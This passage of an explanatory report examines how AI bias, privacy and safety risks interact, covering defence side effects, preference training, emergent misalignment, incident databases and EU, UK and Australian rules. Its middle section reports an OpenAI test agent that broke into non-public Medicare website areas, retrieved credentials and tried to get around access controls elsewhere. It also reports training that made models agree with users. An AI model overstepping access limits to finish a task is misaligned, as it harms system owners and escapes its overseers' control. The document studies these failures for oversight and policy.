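| D | 40 and 30 | 20 and 50 |

The tester sees only the last column. The two products with high leakage have an average bias of 40, and so do the two with low leakage, so the correlation is zero. But the defence raised bias by 20 points in both C and D. The tester can't see this because C and D are careful companies that had also collected better training data, so they started with less bias. If A adds the defence because leakage and bias look unrelated, its bias will rise from 30 to 50.

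Side effects can also be hidden in a correlation because they cancel out, as when the same defence worsens one model's privacy judgements and improves another's, or because they are small compared with the differences between models. Privacy scores in the 42 models range from 48.4 to 91.1, for reasons such as what data a developer used and how it trained the model to refuse. A defence that adds three points of leakage would hardly show up among these differences, although it could matter a great deal to the people whose addresses it exposed.

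Even when two risks are correlated across models, reducing one may not reduce the other. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between avoiding false claims and writing secure code, probably because more capable models are better at both. A developer who reduced false claims by letting a model look things up in an encyclopaedia would have no reason to expect more secure code.

Correlations across models show that a good fairness result does not reliably predict a good privacy result, so a company needs to run both tests. Experiments with defences show that repairing bias can also change privacy risk, which is a reason to repeat both tests after every repair.

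### Preference training

Researchers have studied such side effects in language models for only a few years. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) reviewed 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology. They found that the workshop's focus shifted in 2024 from studying risks in isolation to how they interact. Only nine of the papers dealt with privacy, none of them from 2024.

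An early experiment from that year examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make chatbots helpful and harmless. A model first trains on answers that people preferred, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so that it learns to favour the preferred ones. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models this way on about 100,000 examples from a widely used dataset, and tested each model before training and after each stage. The models are now very old, but testing between stages shows which kind of training caused which change.

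| Test | Overall effect of the training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 | First |
| Failing to recognise immoral acts | Fell from 56.8% to about 39% | Both |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions | Fell by 25% in relative terms | First |
| Revealing a secret from earlier in the conversation | Rose by 12% in relative terms | Second |
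| Toxic language | Hardly changed | The two stages partly cancelled out |

Toxic language also showed no net change, because two effects cancelled out. Some of the preferred answers were toxic, so the first stage made the models slightly more toxic. The rejected answers were toxic more often, so learning to avoid them made the models less toxic again.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models came to agree with more stereotypes because people like answers that agree with them, so training taught the models to agree with users. This could explain more than the researchers claim, because "yes" was always the bad answer in their bias test and the good answer in their ethics test. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, while the ethics test described only immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality. A model that said "yes" to everything would get the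 worst possible score for bias and a perfect one for ethics.

A single habit could therefore have made one score much worse and another better. It might also have contributed to the privacy result, since the testers told a model a secret, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked it to reveal the secret. If so, the risks did share a cause, but the ethics score didn't show that the models had become better at moral judgement. Testers could check this by rewording half of the questions so that the right answer is "yes" for some and "no" for others. Meng and colleagues' measure of agreement with stereotypes may have the same problem, since it also counts how often a model agrees.

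### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the model starts behaving badly across many subjects. For example, a developer might train a model only on code with hidden security holes and find that it also gives reckless advice about medicines. This resembles the side effects of defences, except that the developer needn't have been trying to reduce any risk.

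Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others. They tried different training schedules but found no convincing example of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They also found that training changed the model's internal activations in fairly similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which suggests that the model can't easily keep what it learns about one subject separate from everything else.

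The unevenness was partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues could predict how well aligned the model's answers to each question would be after the narrow training from the activations the question produced beforehand. If this works for other models, a developer could look for the questions most at risk before training and test those first. But Zhang and colleagues' scores measure general alignment. A model that starts to give reckless medical advice has not necessarily become more biased or begun to leak addresses, so a developer would have to test for bias and privacy leaks separately.

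## How do incident records and rules sort cases that belong to two categories?

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental AI agent that it did not plan to release. It asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June.

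The agent did something its developer had not authorised, which is a safety failure. The website belonged to a health insurer, so there was also an obvious privacy question of whether the agent had seen patients' records.

People put the event in several different categories. In its first notice to the Australian authorities, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability". The government's review called the event misaligned activity by an AI model that led to a cyber incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) put it at the end of a long list of Australian data breaches, although nobody has reported that the agent obtained any patient's record. The list includes a 2022 breach that compromised personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank.

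### What did the agent open?

OpenAI first said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (passwords and other means of logging in), according to a notice quoted by Information Age. But it later said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Credentials don't contain information about a patient's health, but someone may be able to use them to reach records that do.

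The same statement described activity involving three other Australian agencies:

| Agency | What OpenAI's models obtained, according to OpenAI | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and information about the website | Individuals' crime records |
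| Victorian Department of Health | Settings and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey answers |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public | Medical records |

At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents also tried to get around access controls and failed. They apparently obtained only public material, so a privacy officer would have nothing to record. A safety engineer would care most about the attempt, because the next website might have weaker controls.

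The Victorian case is unclear for a different reason. OpenAI says that whether its agents should have been able to see the information depends on the department's access policies, so studying the model could not settle the question.

If OpenAI's account is right, the Medicare case involved no known leak of personal information. However, aggregate statistics are not always anonymous. If a table shows that one person in a small town received a rare medicine for a skin condition, a neighbour who knows someone with that condition could work out who the patient is. Whether the Medicare statistics could identify anyone depends on how small the groups in them were.

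### Who investigated, and under which rules?

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* list four partners: Services Australia itself, the country's AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The review's assigned subjects were reporting requirements, arrangements within government, the duties of AI firms, the adequacy of existing laws, and the security of government networks. The terms thus combined AI safety with cybersecurity, but they did not list privacy as a subject or include a privacy regulator as a partner.

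That choice is understandable if the agent saw no personal information. Australia's main rule on reporting privacy breaches, the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, covers only breaches of personal information that are likely to cause someone serious harm. On OpenAI's account, the Medicare case would fall outside it. But if an agent broke into two servers in the same way, and one held averages while the other held patients' files, the scheme could cover only the second break-in, even though the fault in the agent was the same. Investigators also can't tell which kind of case they have until they know what was on the server.

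Criminal law sorts cases by whether somebody has committed an offence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government taskforce would consider that question, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, thought the incident raised it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled news summary, the federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also says the agent had not broken any current law, but it gives no source for this, and the lack of an investigation doesn't establish it.

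No Australian body was responsible for checking the model beforehand. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says that Australia has no federal oversight of AI models. She wants tests to examine how agents carry out a task as well as whether they succeed. Examining the method matters for both categories of risk, because an agent that broke into a health website and found the right figure would get full marks on a test that checked only the final answer.

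Since then, the government has moved towards rules that depend on what an AI system did. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says this makes incident reports compulsory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

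The wording supports EconoTimes. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". If this becomes law, a company might have to report an agent's attempt to break into a website even if the attempt failed and exposed nobody's data. In September, a minister said the government hoped to introduce bills on AI safety standards before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027.

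### Did the sorting cause anything to be missed?

According to documents that Information Age describes, the agent entered the Medicare website on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, on 10 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after that.

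OpenAI's choice of category may have contributed to those last nine days. The company sent the email to an address where the public reports weaknesses in the agency's systems. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. That process is sensible for an ordinary tip about a faulty server, but too slow when an AI system has already used the weakness and may be doing the same elsewhere.

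Still, the email said that an OpenAI model had found and used the weakness, so its readers had the information they needed to treat this as an AI incident. The company sent the email after 83 of the 92 days had passed, so most of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done and its slowness in telling anyone. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed that slowness to checking the facts.

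Kwon described a technical remedy to the committee. According to Infobae, OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said that this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. An alarm like this only has to detect that the agent is somewhere it shouldn't be, and people can decide afterwards whether the case is about safety or privacy.

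### A chatbot whose safeguards weakened

A safety failure can also injure someone without disclosing any information. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that over months of conversations, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations.

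These are allegations. In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had yet decided what part the chatbot played.

OpenAI has, however, accepted that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, the company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. This does not establish what happened to Adam Raine, but it describes a lack of robustness. Testing only short conversations would miss the problem, just as testing only typed CVs would miss a hiring system's trouble with scanned ones.

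If the parents' account is right, the case belongs in both categories, because a system that failed under unusual conditions harmed a person who was using it. Filing the incident only under "harm to a user" could hide the technical fault, and filing it only under "robustness" could hide how serious the case was.

The repairs raise questions about privacy. In the same post, OpenAI said it could refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages so that it could treat teenagers differently. In some cases adults might have to show identification, which he called a compromise of their privacy but thought worthwhile.

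Looking for misbehaving agents can involve a similar trade-off. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian websites. A safety team that runs such a search without consulting a privacy team might not think to ask who can read the customers' conversations and how long the company keeps the results, though there is good reason to ask both.

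### One label or several?

Incident databases differ in how they handle mixed cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lets different organisations attach their own classifications to the same incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe one of these classifications in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. It records a system's goal, technology and technical failures separately. It allows several possible failures per incident and distinguishes known causes from potential ones. This distinction is useful because news reports often describe the injury in detail but give few details about the fault.

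Giving a case multiple labels doesn't settle how many incidents to count. The Medicare case could be counted as one incident, because the same company was running the same kind of test, or as four, because its models approached four agencies. Researchers counting privacy incidents could reasonably choose a different number from those counting safety incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers have described, rather than incidents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) presents its first version, which contained 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The repository sorts them by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings about the risk, whether intentionally or not, and whether before or after deployment. The subject categories consist of seven domains, divided into 23 subdomains.

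That second scheme places "unequal performance across groups" in the domain for discrimination and toxicity, and "lack of capability or robustness" in the domain for AI system safety. The chest X-ray system that reads images well for group A and badly for group B fits both. Someone could also file the Medicare case in two places, either under AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones or under privacy and security, which the repository treats as a single domain.

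The repository gives each risk one domain and one subdomain. That makes the risks easy to search and count, but the counts can't show how often risks overlap. Slattery and colleagues also note that a single reviewer extracted and coded the risks, so their work doesn't show how often two reviewers would have agreed.

High overall agreement between reviewers would not show that they label incidents belonging to two categories consistently. Suppose a database contains 100 incidents, of which 40 involve only privacy, 40 involve only robustness and 20 involve both. Two reviewers give each incident a single label. They agree on the 80 simple cases and choose at random between the two labels for the other 20, so they agree on about ten of those. Their overall agreement is about 90%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers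 would call very good.

The totals would also be wrong, because each reviewer would count about 50 privacy incidents and 50 robustness incidents when there are 60 of each. A rule that privacy always comes first would produce perfect agreement, but it would leave a third of the robustness incidents out of the robustness count. A manager who used that count to decide how many engineers to hire would hire too few.

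A simple improvement is to give incident databases separate fields for what the system did, what fault caused it and who was harmed, and to allow several entries in each. Each case could still have a main label for searching. To test the labels, editors could measure how often labellers agree on cases that belong to two categories, separately from other cases.

### Where official lists put the risks

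Lists that governments and experts use to discuss AI risks don't agree on where the boundaries are:

| List | Bias | Privacy | Robustness or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | With toxic content | With security | With loss of control and other failures |
| NIST's risk-management framework | A characteristic of its own | A characteristic of its own | Part of being valid and reliable |
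| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | A malfunction | A systemic risk | A malfunction |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | No section of its own | No section of its own | A malfunction |

NIST's framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Fairness, privacy and safety are three of them, and robustness belongs to a fourth, which is about whether a system does its job accurately and dependably. The other three are about security, accountability, and whether people can understand how the system reaches its results. NIST describes each characteristic separately but warns that addressing them individually will not make a system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs between them. It would not accept a system that is very secure but unfair, or one that protects privacy but is inaccurate. The right balance depends on the setting, and NIST leaves that decision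 to the organisation.

This approach fits the evidence that a defence against one risk can affect others, because it gives a company a reason to check all the characteristics together after each change. But the framework is voluntary, and a company could complete a separate checklist for each characteristic without comparing them. Whether the company considers the risks together in practice depends on who reads the results.

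The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which brings together experts nominated by many governments. Its 2025 edition divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classed bias as a malfunction, along with unreliability and loss of control, and privacy as a systemic risk, along with effects on jobs and the environment. The usual division into near-term harms and safety concerns would instead group bias with privacy and put reliability elsewhere.

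Both choices are defensible. A biased diagnosis is a wrong result, so it resembles other errors, whereas a warehouse's surveillance cameras can violate privacy while working perfectly. But privacy leakage, as when a chatbot repeats a former applicant's address, looks much more like a malfunction, so any single category for all privacy risks will be wrong for some of them.

The 2026 edition kept the three main headings but concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has sections on reliability and loss of control under malfunctions, but no separate section on bias or privacy. A minister who relied on this report alone would learn much more about unreliable agents than about the people their mistakes affect. The narrower scope does not mean that the experts consider bias and privacy harms solved.

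### How the EU combines and separates them

The European Union's AI Act combines the categories more than most arrangements do in its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants. Once these duties apply, Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article includes one form of bias in this requirement. Developers of systems that keep learning after release will have to eliminate biased feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

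Suppose a hiring system rejects too many women, and the company retrains it each year on the careers of the people it hired. The new data contain few successful women, so the next version rejects even more of them. An engineer can't meet the robustness requirement for this system without examining bias.

Article 15 also covers attacks that developers may need to prevent, detect and respond to, including altered inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Extracting a former applicant's address from a model could therefore be a cybersecurity issue under Article 15 as well as a data protection issue.

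Another provision deals with a conflict between protecting privacy and correcting bias. A company can't easily check whether its system treats ethnic groups equally without knowing people's ethnicity, but EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, would not work. Developers must also limit access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

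The EU changed this provision in 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's draft of November 2025 proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. More companies could then test for bias, but more would also hold data about people's health, religion or ethnicity. Whatever the permission covers, somebody has to weigh the risk of bias against the risk to privacy. If a bias office and a privacy office each followed only its own rules, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

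The Act also uses one definition of a "serious incident" for several kinds of harm, including death, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Specialist bodies remain separate, but an authority that receives a report of a rights breach must inform the public bodies responsible for those rights.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates risks more sharply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four systemic risks of their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy are instead among the examples that companies must consider when they look for further systemic risks.

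A company could therefore consider discrimination, decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and skip the full assessment, but it could not skip the assessment of cyberattacks in the same way. The code also lists discriminatory bias, close to a lack of reliability, among the model tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. This listing does not guarantee that anyone examines bias as closely as the four fixed risks.

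### The UK's narrower institute

In February 2025, the United Kingdom's government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called the change a logical next step and argued that protecting citizens was a government's main job.

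Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the UK government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some the AI Security Institute had earlier promised to study, and said it was unclear who else would deal with them.

An institute that already has access to a new model, staff to test it and thousands of recorded answers could check some of those answers for bias at little extra cost. The government could reply that other British bodies already enforce equality and data protection law, and that a small institute does better work on fewer subjects. But enforcing the law against an employer that uses a biased system is different from testing a model before its release.

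The cross-effects that Meng and colleagues measured are another reason to do so, since a tester who measured only harmful replies would miss any increase in bias caused by a defence against them. Their experiments did not involve the British institute, and Birtwistle's criticism was a warning about the change's possible effects, so neither is evidence that the institute has missed a particular case of bias.

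Such evidence would be hard to find even if the institute had missed something, because someone would have to test the same models for bias at about the same time and compare the results with the institute's. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records for other agents that had misbehaved. This worked only because the records were detailed enough to show what the agent had done, whichever category the case belonged to.

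## When does a fixed division still work?

The argument that a small institute does better work on fewer subjects also applies inside a company. Suppose the company with the AI screening system sets up two permanent teams, one for near-term harms (bias and privacy) and one for safety concerns (robustness and predictability), each with its own budget, manager and tests. There are several good reasons to do this, even though the risks often overlap.

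One reason to keep a fixed division is expertise. Someone who checks a hiring system for bias has to know employment law and how to compare groups that differ in other ways. Someone who attacks the system with altered CVs needs different skills. Four people who each know one subject well will probably find more problems than four who know a little about each. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that separate research communities can pursue independent ideas that a forced synthesis might dilute. But people can specialise without working apart. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist read the same patient's chart, because a drug that one prescribes may harm the organ that the other treats.

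A division also makes it clear who is responsible. If the chat window gives out a former applicant's address, everyone knows which manager should have prevented it. If all employees are responsible for all risks, each may assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. However, one team's work can cause a problem in another team's area. If the safety team's training on altered CVs increases leakage, that team has still met its target and the privacy specialists have changed nothing. Somebody must therefore also be responsible for what happens to applicants, whichever team's work caused it.

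Separate risks can have separate limits, which are easier to enforce than a general promise to be responsible. Google's reliability engineers used to rely on error budgets, which allow a service a set amount of failure. They explain in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) that this worked well for simple web services, but that privacy breaches need a budget of zero. A single score combining reliability and privacy would let excellent reliability make up for a leak.

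But a company can keep separate scores without separate teams, and the same version of the system has to pass every test. Suppose the screening system passes its privacy test in March, the safety team retrains it in May, and it passes its robustness test in June. If the retraining increased leakage, there may never have been a version that met both limits.

The people affected may also need different remedies. A woman the system wrongly rejected may want a recruiter to reconsider her application. A former applicant whose address leaked may want the company to delete his record and find out who saw his address. This is a strong argument for separate complaint procedures, but a weaker one for fixing the problems separately, because everyone's data go into the same model. If several of the few applicants over sixty have their records deleted, the next version will be trained on even less data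 about that group.

Finally, a merged team might neglect one of its subjects. If its manager cares mostly about attacks, bias may get only the leftover time. A separate team with its own budget protects against this, but it is also easy to close. The British government removed bias from its institute's remit with a single decision. The company could instead reserve money for each risk and still have the specialists test every new version together.

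### Does talk of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

In public debate, the worry about neglect is mostly that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss extreme risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk makes people care less about present harms.

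They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

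Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group.

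| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

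A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. The only evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, whose p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, so a large loss of concern is unlikely.

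The experiment measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and months of news coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, someone can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but money a government spends on one is no longer available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as an answer to whether existential risk takes funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms. Hoes herself says only, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

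Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, so the public seems to distinguish the two. But this finding concerns extinction, and most robustness failures are far less severe. People can also distinguish two risks even when both come from the same fault in a model.

### Weak links between parts

Whether a company can safely divide the work depends largely on how strongly the parts affect one another. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the links inside each part.

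Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their average temperatures. Simon compares the boundaries between departments in an organisation to the walls between rooms.

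He also shows how much work independence can save. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 500, because he can set each dial once and leave it. Two teams with separate tests hope to save work in the same way. But if turning one dial moved another, the thief could hear all ten clicks and still not open the safe.

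On this view, a strong link between bias and privacy doesn't count against the usual division, which puts both in the same group. Only links between groups do, such as when training a classifier against altered inputs makes it leak more private information. Simon describes a similar complication in the economy, where most industries deal with only a few others but consumers buy from nearly all of them. In an AI system, the training data and the model's adjustable numbers connect the teams in much the same way, because nearly every fix that involves retraining changes the same numbers.

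Near-decomposability also suggests how much the teams need to tell each other. Once a room's cubicles have reached the same temperature, one thermometer is enough for the room. Similarly, the privacy team may need only a summary of the safety team's results. But this works only if the averages in that summary are informative. Average leakage, for example, can hide much greater leakage for a small group.

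Simon suggests that the world may look neatly divided partly because people fail to notice the systems that aren't. A company can make the same mistake if its teams never run each other's tests after a repair. They will find few links between their risks and may conclude that there are none.

### Two teams repairing one model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the privacy team must reduce the screening system's leakage by 10 points, and the safety team must reduce its vulnerability to altered CVs by 10 points. Each unit of a team's defence lowers its own risk by 1 point but raises the other team's risk by *c* points. If both teams supply *x* units, each gains *x* points and loses *cx* to the other team, so they need

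x − cx = 10, or x = 10 / (1 − c).

| *c* | Net reduction if each team stops at 10 units | Units each team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Above 1 | Both risks increase | No amount is enough |

When *c* is 0.2, the division works fairly well. Each team has to do 25% more work than it would alone, and it will notice the shortfall if it retests the system after the other team's repair. When *c* is 0.8, each team has to do five times as much as it would alone. A single team using the same two defences would also need 50 units of each, so merging the teams would help only if working together led them to choose better defences, such as filtering addresses out of the chat window's replies.

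If the effect runs in only one direction, the company can keep the two teams separate as long as they work in the right order. Suppose each unit of the safety team's defence adds 0.8 points of leakage, while the privacy team's defence has no effect on robustness. If the safety team goes first and supplies 10 units, it adds 8 points of leakage. The privacy team then supplies 18 units, and both teams reach their targets. If the privacy team goes first and stops at 10 units, the safety team's work undoes most of the privacy improvement, and the privacy team has to start again. In language models, fixing bias increased privacy risks more often than fixing privacy increased bias, so a company that retrains a model for both should probably start with bias.

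When the effects run in both directions but differ in size, *c* and *d*, the teams can reach their targets only if *c* × *d* is below 1. This condition doesn't depend on the scale used to score each risk. Doubling every leakage score, for example, would double *c* but halve *d*, leaving their product unchanged.

The model assumes that side effects grow in proportion to the defence, which may not be true in practice. Side effects also vary from one AI system to another, so the company would have to measure *c* for its own. Some are helpful, and if *c* is −0.2, each team needs only about 8.3 units. A later defence can also wipe out an earlier one. Fifty units of noise might make the system useless for choosing applicants. The calculation also ignores every other risk and doesn't show who bears the remaining risk, so both teams could meet their targets while applicants over sixty became worse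 off.

### Four arrangements for the screening system

Suppose applicants have been hiding text in their CVs to get higher scores, and the safety team retrains the model to resist this. The retraining works, but an attacker can now more easily tell that the former monk who became an accountant once applied to the company. How soon the company notices this privacy risk depends on how it organises the work.

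Under a fixed division, the safety team runs its own tests and installs the new version. The privacy team discovers the leak at its next scheduled test, which may be six months away. This arrangement needs the least coordination and suits complaints that clearly concern one team. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that a clean division of labour can help groups build broad coalitions without first settling their disagreements, but that it can miss problems where the categories overlap. Many organisations and laws divide the work this way, which shows that it is practical but not that it catches as many problems as the alternatives.

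A division with compulsory cross-checks would probably catch the leak before release. The safety team would have to run the bias and privacy tests on the new version. If a score had worsened by more than an agreed amount, the safety team could install the new version only with the consent of the team responsible for that score. With four risks, each repair requires three extra sets of tests, so twelve repairs a year require 36.

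Cross-checks can still miss a gradual increase. If the limit is 1 point per repair and ten repairs each add 0.9, leakage rises by 9 points without anyone having to ask for consent. The company can prevent this by also comparing each version with the original. Small groups are harder to protect. If the test data include only 20 applicants over sixty, a fall from 16 correct decisions to 14 could easily be chance.

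The tests also have to be demanding, since direct requests for private data can miss a leak. Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker blocked by a defence can exploit the defence's side effect instead, for example by extracting private data from a model that no longer helps with crimes. Their laboratory experiments on models are good evidence that cross-checks would find real side effects, but they did not study a company that uses such checks.

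The third arrangement keeps the teams but allows several labels per case. If the former monk complains that a stranger knew about his application, the company labels the complaint both privacy and robustness, and both teams investigate. If 20 of every 100 complaints need two labels, the teams carry out 120 investigations instead of 100. One person still has to be in charge of each case, or the applicant may get two contradictory answers. This arrangement doesn't address harms that nobody reports, and the monk may never learn what the attacker found out. The AI Incident Database already accepts several classifications of the same incident, which shows that the idea is workable but not that extra labels lead to better repairs.

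### Starting from the loss

The fourth arrangement is hazard analysis, which starts with a harm that people want to avoid and traces how it could happen. Engineers have long used versions of it for aircraft and nuclear power stations. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson of MIT argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people in it, because accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. She and John Thomas later developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it for AI. The company could apply it to its screening system in four steps:

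1. List the losses, such as a qualified applicant missing out on a job or a former applicant losing her privacy. Then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses, and decide which parts of the process the company can control.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each decision, ask when it would be unsafe to make it, to leave it out, to make it too early or late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
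4. Work out how each unsafe decision could come about, for example because someone lacks information, misunderstands the system or relies on a faulty part.

The diagram in the second step would show that recruiters see only the CVs the system passes, so nobody at the company learns whether the rejected applicants were qualified. Neither team's tests would reveal this. The system might be rejecting good people because it copied prejudiced managers or because it can't read scans. The company can have recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without first deciding whether to call the problem bias or a lack of robustness.

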